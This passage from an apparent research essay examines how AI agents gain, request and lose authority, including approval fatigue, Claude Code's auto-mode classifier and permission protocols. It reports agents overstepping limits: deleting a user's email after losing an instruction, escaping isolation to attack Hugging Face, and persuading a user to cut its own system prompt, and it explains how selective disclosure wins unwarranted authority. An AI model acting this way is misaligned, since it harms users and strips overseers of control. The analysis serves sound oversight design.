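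### Reasons for an agent to seek authority

An agent can also gain authority without proposing anything, by behaving in ways that lead people to grant it more. *Modeling Assistant's Autonomy Constraints as a Means for Improving Autonomous Assistant-Agent Design* (Altshuler and Sarne, 2018) describes an agent designed to do this. In the experiment, 679 people played a 20-round investment game that started with 100 virtual dollars. In each round, the user chose how much money to entrust to the agent, which put it all into one of eight stocks. The user saw the gain or loss but not which stock the agent had picked. The agent took a commission of 0.2% of the money entrusted to it, whether the investment made or lost money.

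One version of the agent always chose the stock with the highest expected return. The other, adaptive version also predicted what share of their money the user would entrust to it in the next round after each possible result. It learned to do this from the choices of 495 earlier players, and it gave equal weight to the expected return and the expected share.

Suppose a safe stock has an expected return of 3%, and the user would probably entrust 70% of her money to the agent afterward. A risky stock has an expected return of 5% but a greater chance of a loss, so the expected share is only 60%. Adding return and share gives 0.73 for the safe stock and 0.65 for the risky one, so the agent picks the safe stock. Once the user has seen several good rounds, a loss alarms her less, and the expected shares might be 78% for the safe stock and 77% for the risky one. The totals are then 0.81 and 0.82,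 so the agent picks the risky stock.

The real agent followed the same pattern, starting with safer stocks and moving to riskier ones as its position became more secure. In tests on two sets of stocks, users entrusted 64% and 77% of their funds to this adaptive agent, compared with 54% and 41% to the one that always maximised expected return. The adaptive agent earned more commission, and its users also made more profit and were much more satisfied. The return-maximising agent did worse because users cut its funds after losses that were only bad luck.

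Altshuler and Sarne show that an agent can gain more authority by accounting for how people react to results. But their agent never asked for authority, and it sought more only because they had programmed it to. The experiment doesn't show that today's language models behave this way unprompted. The outcome was also good partly because the riskier stocks had better expected returns. A user who sees only results can't tell that her agent earned its authority with safe choices and is now using it for risky ones. Restricting what an agent may request wouldn't prevent this, so the user would also need a way to see its choices, including those it made without asking her first.

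When an agent does ask, a well-worded request may win it more authority than the facts justify. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation can make people more likely to accept a recommendation without revealing the basis for it, and that selective disclosure can change a decision even if every statement is true. An agent that wants a higher limit could mention the late fee and leave out that the supplier often waives it. A fixed request form that requires the amount, the deadline, the cost of refusing and the cheapest alternative would reduce this risk. The agent would still choose what to write in each field, so the owner should be able to check the important facts from another source.

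*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) describes a case of an agent influencing its own instructions. The researchers interviewed ten women who had built or modified AI companions, nine of whom regarded the agent as a romantic partner. One participant had written a system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour. The agent told her that the prompt was too controlling, and she deleted much of it at what she called its "strong suggestion".

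This was a proposal to change the agent's general instructions, which goes further than a request to do one thing. It shows that such a request can succeed, at least with someone who sees the agent as a partner. But this is one user's account, and the interview doesn't separate the agent's influence on her from that of other users, whose practices she had also been reading about. She kept the right to step in when the agent made mistakes. An owner with no attachment to her payment agent might react differently.

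Other participants had ways of limiting the agent's influence. Before discussing a new tool with her agent, one decided which permissions she could accept. Another let her agent order food freely but had it ask before spending money. Setting a limit before hearing the request seems a sensible defence against persuasion, although the interviews don't show how well it works.

### Contractions at once, expansions after a decision

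If an owner tells her agent to stop paying a supplier, she shouldn't have to wait for it to agree. Yang therefore proposes that a change reducing the agent's authority may take effect immediately, while a change expanding it needs the owner's approval. Yang doesn't report an experiment testing this design.

The usual justification is that a mistaken contraction wastes time, whereas a mistaken expansion can lose money that nobody can recover. To test this, suppose a warning is correct with probability p. The owner loses L if nobody acts on a correct warning, and F if the software contracts the agent's authority because of a false one. Contracting immediately is better on average when pL > (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p > F/(L + F).

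Suppose the warning is that someone may have hijacked the agent, which can still spend 5,000 euros this week. Acting on a false alarm would cost a 40-euro late fee. The agent's authority should be reduced immediately if the warning has at least a 0.8% chance of being right (40/5,000).

The answer is different if the agent is partway through a task. Suppose it has paid three instalments of 500 euros on an order, and the supplier will keep all 1,500 if the last instalment doesn't arrive tonight. Stopping that payment in response to a warning protects 500 euros but puts 1,500 at risk, so it makes sense only if the warning has more than a 75% chance of being right. If the owner has no time to check the warning, an automatic contraction could easily do more harm than the problem it was meant to prevent.

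A contraction can also stop an agent from repairing damage. In the companion study, one agent changed files on its user's computer and broke its own messaging connection. The user responded by restricting it to read-only access, a reasonable precaution that also prevented the agent from restoring the files itself. Feng, Xiao and Shen don't report that this caused a further problem.

When an agent reduces its own authority, someone else has to take over its decisions and may be unprepared if the handback is abrupt. The robot experiments show a related difficulty, since giving control to the software took it away from the operator. Whether a switch expands or contracts authority therefore depends on whose authority is being described. The asymmetric rule should refer to the agent's authority, but designers shouldn't assume that reducing that authority places no burden on everyone else.

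We can keep the rule with one amendment. A contraction should immediately stop the agent from starting anything new, but still let it take a short list of finishing steps for work already under way. The owner should write the list in advance, because an agent that could decide what counted as unfinished business could use the exception to ignore the contraction. She should also be able to order a complete stop, accepting the consequences.

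Some proposals expand authority in one respect and reduce it in another. For example, an agent might offer to consult the owner about every foreign invoice if she raises its limit on domestic ones. The protocol should treat such a proposal as an expansion, because otherwise an agent could gain authority immediately by attaching a small concession. Cancelling an earlier contraction is also an expansion, so an agent restricted because of a false alarm stays restricted until the owner responds, unless she has set the restriction to expire.

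The right to narrow an agent's authority is safer to share than the right to expand it. The owner could let her bookkeeper pause payments without letting him approve any. But someone who wants a supplier to go unpaid could misuse the right to pause, so the owner should limit how long a pause can last without her confirmation.

### Limits on asking again

An agent's right to propose can undermine its owner's right to decide if the agent can repeat a refused request without limit. Suppose the owner approves a bad request only 10% of the time. If she judges each repetition independently, the chance that she approves it at least once is 41% after five requests and 65% after ten. She might instead become more suspicious each time, or she might stop reading carefully, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

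Feng, Xiao and Shen also examined the code and instructions of twelve open-source projects for personal agents, and found that they respond very differently to a user's refusal. N.E.K.O, a companion system, waits longer before its next invitation if the user declines a game. Leon, an assistant, uses a language model to judge whether a reply was a refusal, and if so makes similar suggestions less often. The model could mistake a reply such as "maybe later" for a refusal, or fail to recognize it as one. GAIA, another assistant, instructs its model not to repeat an offer that the user has declined, but no code enforces this. Miru, a companion, writes the user's response into its record of the relationship, and the researchers found no code that shows this note to the user.

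These systems mostly suggested activities or sent messages, and the researchers read the code without running it. Their comparison still matters for requests for authority, because a limit that exists only in a prompt depends on the agent it is supposed to restrain. Software outside the agent should count the requests and block repeats.

A complete ban on repeating refused requests would go too far. If the owner refuses the 740-euro payment in the morning and the supplier threatens to stop deliveries that afternoon, she would want to know about the threat. The agent could therefore repeat a refused request if a material fact has changed and it says what changed. Otherwise, it should wait until a date the owner has chosen. It should be able to warn her or propose reducing its own authority at any time, but a warning shouldn't include a request for more authority.

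The limit also has to cover different versions of the same request. An agent that is refused a limit of 800 euros might ask for 600, then 700, then 800, or get another agent to ask. Counting requests by their effect on the owner's exposure would catch more of these repeats than comparing their wording. Smaller requests can be reasonable compromises, so the owner might allow one counter-proposal before the waiting period begins.

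### When principals disagree

The agent might also take a refused request to someone else. Suppose the company has three partners, each with authority over the account. If any of them can approve an expansion, the agent needs to persuade only the most lenient. A ranking like OpenAI's chain of command can settle a conflict between a developer and a user, but it doesn't help with partners of equal rank.

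Hasan and colleagues list voting, debate, consensus and human approval as ways for a team to reach decisions. Their model can represent all four, but they don't test which works best for changes of authority. To see how much the choice matters, suppose each partner independently approves 80% of good requests and 10% of bad ones.

| Who must approve | Good requests approved | Bad requests approved |
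|---|---|---|
| Any one partner | 99% | 27% |
| Two of the three | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

A majority rule does well here because the partners make mistakes independently. If all three read the same persuasive but misleading message, they may make the same mistake, and the second signature adds little protection. It would help if at least one partner checked the facts without relying on the agent's account.

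The calculation also assumes that a request is either good or bad, but partners may disagree about what the company should do. One may want to pay suppliers early to keep their goodwill, while another wants to save the cash for wages. Mirsky and colleagues argue that disagreements about facts, plans and interests need different responses, and that combining several people's positions into one recommendation can hide whose priorities prevailed. An agent that reports "the partners support a higher limit" after a two-to-one vote leaves out the third partner's dissent, even though it will also spend that partner's money.

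For changes that put shared money at risk, unanimous approval is therefore easier to defend than it appears from the table. It will block some good requests, though fewer if the partners give each person authority over a separate budget. For contractions, any one partner can be allowed to stop new payments until the others respond. This extends the asymmetric rule to a group, but it also lets each partner obstruct the others, so the pause needs a time limit and a procedure for resolving the dispute.

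Standing instructions can be harder to combine. In Electric Elves, Scerri and colleagues let users require particular actions as well as forbid them. An agent can always obey two prohibitions at once, but a requirement may conflict with a prohibition. If one partner requires the agent to pay every bill by its due date and another forbids payments above 500 euros, the agent can't obey both when a 740-euro invoice arrives. The software should check for such conflicts when a partner adds an instruction. If it finds one later, the agent should withhold the payment and notify both partners rather than follow the instruction that gives it more authority.

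### The design requirement and a test

A protocol should let the agent propose expanding or reducing what it is allowed to do, but only people with authority over the resource should be able to approve an expansion, either case by case or through a rule they have set in advance. A reduction should stop new work immediately, apart from exceptions written beforehand. The agent shouldn't be able to change who decides, how silence is interpreted or how often it may ask, and software it can't alter should enforce those rules.

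The main uncertainty is how much people lose when an agent has to wait for an answer, and how many harmful expansions of its authority they approve when it asks. A trial could randomly assign people to agents that never ask for more authority, agents that may ask for it, and agents that may take it and report afterwards. The tasks should include some where more authority helps and some where it does harm, with enough money at stake for participants to care. Researchers could then compare losses, delays, and the shares of good and bad requests that people approve. Among people whose agents may ask, half could receive requests in free text and half on a fixed form, to test whether persuasive language changes how much authority people grant.

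## Whether a person's approval amounts to agreement

If only people can approve an expansion of an agent's authority, their approval has to amount to agreement. Suppose the owner is queuing at the airport when her phone shows "Raise invoice limit to 800 euros?" and she taps "Approve". She has agreed to the change only if she understands it, including that the new limit will apply to every supplier until day 14. She must also be able to refuse without consequences she can't accept, and be paying enough attention that she would have refused a bad request.

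Whether she was paying attention is the hardest of these to check, because it depends on how she would have responded to a different request, one she didn't receive. Her tap to approve looks the same whether or not she read the message.

### What an approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic had reported 93% in an earlier engineering post. In the August post, Anthropic interprets the high rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it concedes that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

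The rate alone can't tell us which explanation is right. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 2% of them are bad. Two reviewers could each approve 970 requests with opposite results:

| | Careful reviewer | Habitual reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Good requests approved | 970 of 980 | 950 of 980 |
| Bad requests approved | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

An approval rate is more informative when bad requests are common. If 50 of the 1,000 requests were bad, a reviewer who refused only 30 must have approved at least 20 bad ones. But if 30 or fewer were bad, the same 97% approval rate is consistent with the reviewer catching all of them or none.

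A rising approval rate may reflect either habit or an improved agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more likely to approve. The effort reviewers put into their comments pointed more to habit than to justified trust. However, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that reviewers' behaviour changed without the expected decline in the language of their comments.

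Claude Code users reject the agent's plans, which are larger decisions, 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. This suggests that the same people read some requests more closely than others. But plans may also need changes more often, and users may reject one just to ask for a better version.

### Testing people with a dangerous request

Testing whether people would refuse a bad request requires showing them one. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous.

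The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An approval can be weak evidence that a request is good. Suppose again that 2% of requests are bad, and that a reviewer approves every good request but catches bad ones only at the testers' rate of 13.6%. After her review, 1.7% of the approved requests are still bad. A reviewer who caught 90% of bad requests would reduce that share to 0.2%. The testers' rate is also below the 25% at which asking became better than stopping in the earlier off-switch example.

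An owner might do better than the testers if her own money were at stake. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake, and some may have assumed that the researchers wouldn't let anything go wrong. But the stakes stayed the same throughout the session, so they don't easily explain why the testers did worse as it went on. Boredom in a paid study might explain the decline, as might the fatigue that Anthropic suspects in real use.

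### Automatic review in Claude Code

Anthropic responded by having software do most of the reviewing. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules allow some routine actions, and a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, checks others before they run. A quick filter errs towards blocking, then a slower check re-evaluates whatever it flagged. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

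When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

Anthropic's two posts give these error rates:

| What the classifier reviewed | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions in Anthropic employees' sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped | Missed 17% |
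| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| The 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | Missed 11% |

The slower check makes auto mode less annoying but less strict. The quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases of overstepping. Adding the slower check cut the false blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. With only 52 real cases of overstepping, the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

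In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The classifier had replaced the human reviewer, but it still had to infer what the user's approval covered from what the user had said earlier.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. A model graded the harm, and the figures don't show how often such harm occurs in sessions that weren't flagged.

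Anthropic concludes that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. But the company is judging its own product, and it has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. In one of the outside tests it commissioned, the safety company Apollo Research tried artificial attacks on the classifier, and Anthropic then made changes that reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%.

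The comparison is also with typical users, who may not review carefully. According to the engineering post, auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who does review carefully. The August post still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans. Users who had set their own default kept it, and those who had never chosen one received a notice and were moved to auto mode. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans.

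The new default lets the agent do more without asking, but it also suspends some very broad permissions that users had granted. A user who never read the notice has agreed to neither change. The new default may well protect her better than her own clicking did, but that doesn't show that she consented.

### Formal and real authority

People can have the right to decide without making the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. A manager who knows too little to judge a proposal will often approve whatever an informed subordinate recommends, so the subordinate has real authority even though the manager keeps formal authority.

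In their basic model, the principal learns enough to choose for herself with probability E, and the agent learns enough to make a proposal with probability e. If the principal is informed, she chooses the option she likes best, which is worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, she accepts its proposal. That is worth B with probability α, which measures how often their interests coincide, and otherwise 0. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The principal's expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, is:

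E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose the owner investigates 10% of proposals well enough to judge them, the agent is informed 90% of the time, and their interests coincide 80% of the time. She makes the real decision in 10% of cases and the agent does in 81%. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough to act.

Approving a proposal without investigating it can be reasonable. Suppose a person's preferred outcome is worth 10 to her, and the agent is informed 90% of the time and shares her interests 80% of the time. Investigating fully, rather than not at all, adds 10 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 2.8 to her payoff. If the agent is informed 99% of the time and shares her interests 95% of the time, investigating adds only about 0.6. As the agent improves, she has less reason to check its proposals, and more of the real authority passes to the agent even though nobody has changed the terms of the delegation.

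In the model, the agent's proposals are never worse for the principal than doing nothing, but a payment to a fraudster can be much worse. An owner who stops investigating because most proposals are good may therefore be exposed to rare, large losses.

Software developers face the same trade-off between checking and saving effort. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of surveyed practitioners reviewed an agent's changes step by step. One interviewee said that following an agent too closely turned its user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

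The division of decisions in Claude Code also resembles Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20% of decisions about how to carry out the work. Users could still intervene in the decisions Claude made, so they kept formal authority over them.

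People who let an agent decide how to carry out a task don't necessarily give up anything they wanted to keep, since many use an agent to avoid choosing each command. The difference between approving a task and approving how it is done matters more when the method has consequences the user would care about. A business owner may decide that suppliers should be paid and leave the method to her agent, but she would probably still want to decide whether to pay an unfamiliar account.

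### Approving plans and steps

Asking people to approve a plan gives them fewer decisions to make but makes each one more important. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people, who used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its steps as it worked, and others could do both or neither.

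Editing helped when a plan was clearly flawed. One plan combined two actions in a single step, and the agent then left out a transaction. Nobody who had to accept this plan got the correct result, compared with 10–13% of those who could edit it. But editing also damaged good plans. It reduced the average scores of three plans from a perfect 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

Correcting individual steps helped with a different kind of error. In one task the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct its steps got the right result 22–23% of the time, compared with 3–6% for those who couldn't. Across all six tasks, involvement in planning made no significant difference to the share of correct results and didn't help people judge when to trust a plan. Those involved in both planning and execution reported a higher mental workload.

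*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 48 people supervised agents on live websites using four oversight strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies didn't improve people's ability to correct such actions as much, even when the actions were visible. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgment. This partly supports asking questions when an action looks risky, but it doesn't show how well a system could choose those moments.

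The timing of requests also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy et al., 2025) presents a model that weighs the time a check takes against the time needed to find an error, correct it and redo the work that followed. In a trial with 48 people, checkpoints chosen by the model reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The model treats mistakes as lost time, so it doesn't suit irreversible bank transfers, which need a check before the money leaves even if that is slower.

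### Why people miss errors

More information doesn't necessarily help people judge an agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

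In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each. In some tasks, a coding agent produced work that passed the available checks but contained a hidden defect. Although the participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, they corrected only 28 of the 71 defects. For 34 of the 43 defects they did not correct, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking the owner whether she is sure would therefore be a poor way to find out whether she has checked.

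Time and skill were better predictors. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Advanced programmers corrected 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that supervising automated work weakens the abilities needed to supervise it. For example, an owner who no longer pays bills herself may gradually get worse at spotting a strange one.

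People also can't judge effects that a request doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative, typically because they showed a command rather than its effect on the user's files. The owner would have the same difficulty if the prompt were "Update payment policy", without the new limit or its end date.

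### Fewer requests and fixed budgets

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited supply, and each request uses some of it. The model helps explain why sending more requests can leave an owner less well protected, though it is not a study of people.

Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a week, two of them bad. An owner who sees them all and catches 15% of the bad ones stops an average of 0.3 bad requests a week. Software could instead send her only the 20 that look riskiest and let the agent proceed with the rest. If she then catches half the bad requests she sees, she stops more than before only if the software sends her more than 30% of the bad ones. The simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) similarly show that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the important ones remain.

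Some products already sort requests by risk. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person who needs to change an action's details, which is more useful than a yes-or-no prompt when a request is nearly right.

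A budget that the bank enforces caps the owner's losses even if she reads none of the requests. The agent could still pay the wrong supplier within the limit, so a budget works best for payments that are small, frequent and recoverable.

Many people grant broad permissions to avoid prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some system commands run without approval. Nearly all of these users had a rule that allowed any command, outright or in effect. Such rules save attention, but unlike a budget, they don't limit how much damage the agent can do.

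Developers also set limits and shape plans before an agent starts work. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found both practices, along with live monitoring and later review, in interviews with 17 experienced developers.

### Planted requests and second reviewers

Planted bad requests can test whether an owner checks what she approves, which her approval rate doesn't show. Software outside the agent could occasionally show her a fake request, such as a payment to a supplier whose bank details have changed, and record whether she refuses it. The software must ensure that approving the fake request moves no money. She should know that these tests happen, but not when, and she should see her result immediately after each one.

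A few tests give only a rough estimate of how often a person catches bad requests. If she refuses eight of ten planted requests, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate is 44% to 97%. The tests also need to vary, since someone who has learned to spot altered bank details may still miss an inflated bill.

Planted requests might also renew her attention, though perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants corrected 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came in between. They improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing their results. Practice may account for some of that gain, and 11 tasks are too few to show how often she would need reminders.

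A second reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and Anthropic's data suggest that people and its classifier often missed the same dangerous commands. Testers refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Adding a tester's review to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

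It also matters whether the classifier or the person makes the final decision. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If the classifier had referred these commands to the testers instead of blocking them, and the testers had responded the same way, most of its protection would have been lost. People might pay more attention to a rare request with a clear warning than to one prompt among dozens, but this experiment didn't test that.

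The owner's bookkeeper could provide a more independent check by comparing invoices with delivery records. *Habituation at the Gate* suggests that when several people share the reviewing, they should rotate, and someone else should inspect decisions after a long run of approvals. Such a run should trigger an inspection but not count as evidence of carelessness, because the approvals may all be justified.

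### What is left of the three views

The view that the principal alone decides is much weaker in practice if it relies on frequent approvals. The owner keeps formal authority, but an agent that can usually count on her approval has much of the real authority. The view remains strong where she sets limits in advance and the bank enforces them, because her protection then doesn't depend on her attention to each request. Treating silence as refusal also still protects her, because it doesn't require her attention.

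The two-way view depends more on informed approval. If the owner accepts proposals by habit, the agent in effect sets the terms for both sides. Negotiation is more credible at the planning stage, where Claude Code users reject proposals far more often. It may also work for occasional changes that the owner has time to discuss.

Shifting authority by rule is the least affected because it avoids many of these individual approvals. But the owner still has to approve the rule, and she can do that carelessly too. The broad permissions that Claude Code users grant show how one hasty decision can have a larger effect than many hasty approvals. A rule is therefore an improvement only if it limits losses and has an end date, and the owner understands both.

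### The design requirement and a trial of approval

A protocol should treat a person's approval as agreement to expand an agent's authority only if the request states the new limit, how long it lasts and the most she could lose. Refusing should be as easy as approving and leave the existing terms in force. Requests to change scope should be rare and look different from routine prompts. If there is no evidence that the person refuses bad requests, her approval should cover at most one action, within a loss limit that software enforces separately.

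It is still unclear which arrangement catches the most bad requests over months of ordinary work. An independent team could randomly assign people to one of four arrangements: approving each action, approving plans, setting a budget and answering only flagged requests, or using automatic review. Participants should have their own money or work at stake, and the team should plant bad requests that include subtle errors as well as obvious dangers. If each person received one planted request, the trial would need about 105 people per group to have a good chance of distinguishing a 14% catch rate from a 30% one.

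*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes between controls that exist on paper, controls that operate during an action and controls that change the outcome. The trial should measure changes in outcomes, including the losses people avoided, the good requests they refused and the time they spent.

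## How a change is recorded and made known

Suppose the owner reads the agent's request at the airport, understands it, and agrees that it may pay the 740-euro invoice. Her agreement is only a message in a chat, which neither her bank nor her bookkeeper can see. The bank will reject the payment if its own limit is still 500 euros. Even the agent may no longer have the message in its context by the time it pays.

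### Two places to keep the terms

The terms of a delegation can be written in the conversation or in any standing instructions and notes that the agent reads. The owner can write whatever she likes there, including terms that no bank offers as a setting, such as "pay the regular suppliers on time, but go easy on the cash before wages on Friday". But these terms work only if the agent still has the text when it acts and interprets it as she meant it.

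Terms can also be stored in a permission system, software that checks each action against a list of rights. The bank's payment limit works this way, so it applies regardless of what the agent remembers or believes. However, a permission system can enforce only the distinctions built into it. In Gmail, for example, the permission that lets outside software archive a message also lets it move the message to the bin, so a user can't allow one and block the other.

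The owner's instructions to the agent can differ from the limit the bank has on file. If she has approved a payment of 740 euros but the bank's limit is still 500, the payment fails and she pays a late fee. If she has told the agent to go back to 500 but the bank still allows 800, only the agent's memory of that instruction prevents a payment she has forbidden. This second mismatch is more dangerous and harder to notice, because everything appears normal until the agent forgets the instruction.

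According to Rivet's *Approvals*, the documentation for a system that runs coding agents, a user's answer to an agent's permission request by design doesn't change which files or network addresses the agent can reach. By default, the system also approves every such request automatically and stores no record that the agent asked, so an owner who keeps that setting has no decisions to review later.

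### When the terms are only instructions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how an OpenClaw agent had deleted email from her inbox. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to wait for her confirmation before acting. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so agents on long jobs replace the older parts of a conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Yue said that her instruction to wait was lost during compaction. The agent started deleting email, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it.

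Both the account and the explanation come from one user, but the explanation is plausible because a summary of thousands of messages can easily omit a one-line restriction. Her earlier test couldn't have revealed the problem, since the small inbox never triggered compaction. Similarly, an owner who watches her agent respect a limit for two days hasn't learned whether it will still do so after 200 invoices.

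Read-only access would have protected the inbox, but Yue wanted the agent to delete messages once she had agreed to a list. She needed a delete permission that took effect only after she confirmed and covered only the messages on the list. Only a permission system can guarantee those limits, because an instruction just describes them.

Models have also gone outside their scope at OpenAI, whose rules on scope are among the most detailed. The company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test that should have kept them isolated. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Both cases are a reason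 to doubt that a clear statement of scope is enough. But neither compares written limits with enforced ones, and they don't show that software limits always hold, since the agents in July also got past technical isolation.

It also matters whether a permission is attached to the agent as a whole or to a task. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project on infrastructure for agents, argues that an agent with a legitimate goal can find an illegitimate way to reach it. A permission attached to the agent as a whole does not prevent this. For example, the owner's agent needs bank access to pay suppliers. If that access also lets it add new payees, a limit per invoice protects her less than she thinks.

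### What current protocols can express

When you click "Allow" to let a program read your calendar, the program usually gets access through a standard called OAuth. It receives an access token, a piece of data that it sends with each request to show what it may do. The token typically carries permission labels, called scopes, such as `files:read`. A scope like this can distinguish reading from writing, but it has no field for an amount, a supplier or a deadline.

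Two extensions to OAuth, both published in 2023, are relevant to renegotiation. *Step-up authentication* lets a service reject a request and ask the person to log in again if their login is too old or too weak. It checks the person's identity but doesn't change what the program may do. *Rich authorization requests* replace the labels with a structured description, which could name one payment to one supplier. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product developer Vivek Vuppala, recommends these requests for agents but points out that they don't settle what a person may delegate. The organisation has to decide that, and the receiving system has to enforce the decision.

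Four other protocols deal with changes during the work:

- The Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol (GNAP) is an internet standard for issuing tokens through a negotiation that can continue over time. It covers much of the same ground as OAuth but isn't compatible with it.
- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Its authorisation rules are optional and build on OAuth.
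- Agent2Agent is the A2A protocol mentioned earlier, through which agents give each other tasks.
- The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) connects coding agents to the editors in which people supervise them.

The comparison below uses GNAP as published in October 2024, the 28 July 2026 revision of MCP, version 1.0 of A2A and the draft of version 2 of ACP. Here, "agent" includes the software that runs it.

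| Protocol | Who can start a change | Message that carries it | Is the reason stated? | Is the duration stated? | Is a counter-offer possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNAP (RFC 9635) | The agent; the owner can withdraw a grant, but outside the protocol | A `PATCH` request to the address for continuing the grant | No standard field | In the reply, as the token's lifetime | Partly: the server can grant less, or refuse and let the agent ask again |
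| OAuth step-up authentication | The service, by rejecting a request | An error that asks for a newer or stronger login | Optional error text | Only the maximum age of the login | No |
| OAuth rich authorization requests | The agent, in a new request | `authorization_details` | Only if the service defines a field | The same, apart from the token's lifetime | Partly: the server can grant less |
| MCP | The service, by rejecting a request; the agent then asks for more | A 403 error marked `insufficient_scope` | Optional text, written by the service | No | No, though a service can put questions to the user |
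| A2A | The agent doing the work | The task state `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` | Only in free text or by private convention | Not defined | Only in free text |
| ACP (version 2 draft) | The agent, by asking; the user, by changing settings | `session/request_permission` | Optional description | "Once" or "always" | Partly: the user picks from options the agent wrote |

None of the six requires the agent to give a reason. MCP has room for one, but the service writes it. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the user learns that the operation needs permission to write files, but not why the agent wants to write one. Similarly, an owner who received "payment permission required" would not learn about the late fee.

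The messages are also designed mainly to expand an agent's authority. In MCP, an agent that needs another permission asks for a new token that covers the new permission and all those it requested before. This is reasonable because a token with only the new permission could stop the agent from finishing its other work. The Agentic AI Foundation says the rule supports long tasks that need more privileges as new information comes in. But the agent's authority grows with each request, and nothing in this exchange prompts anyone to remove permissions the agent has finished using.

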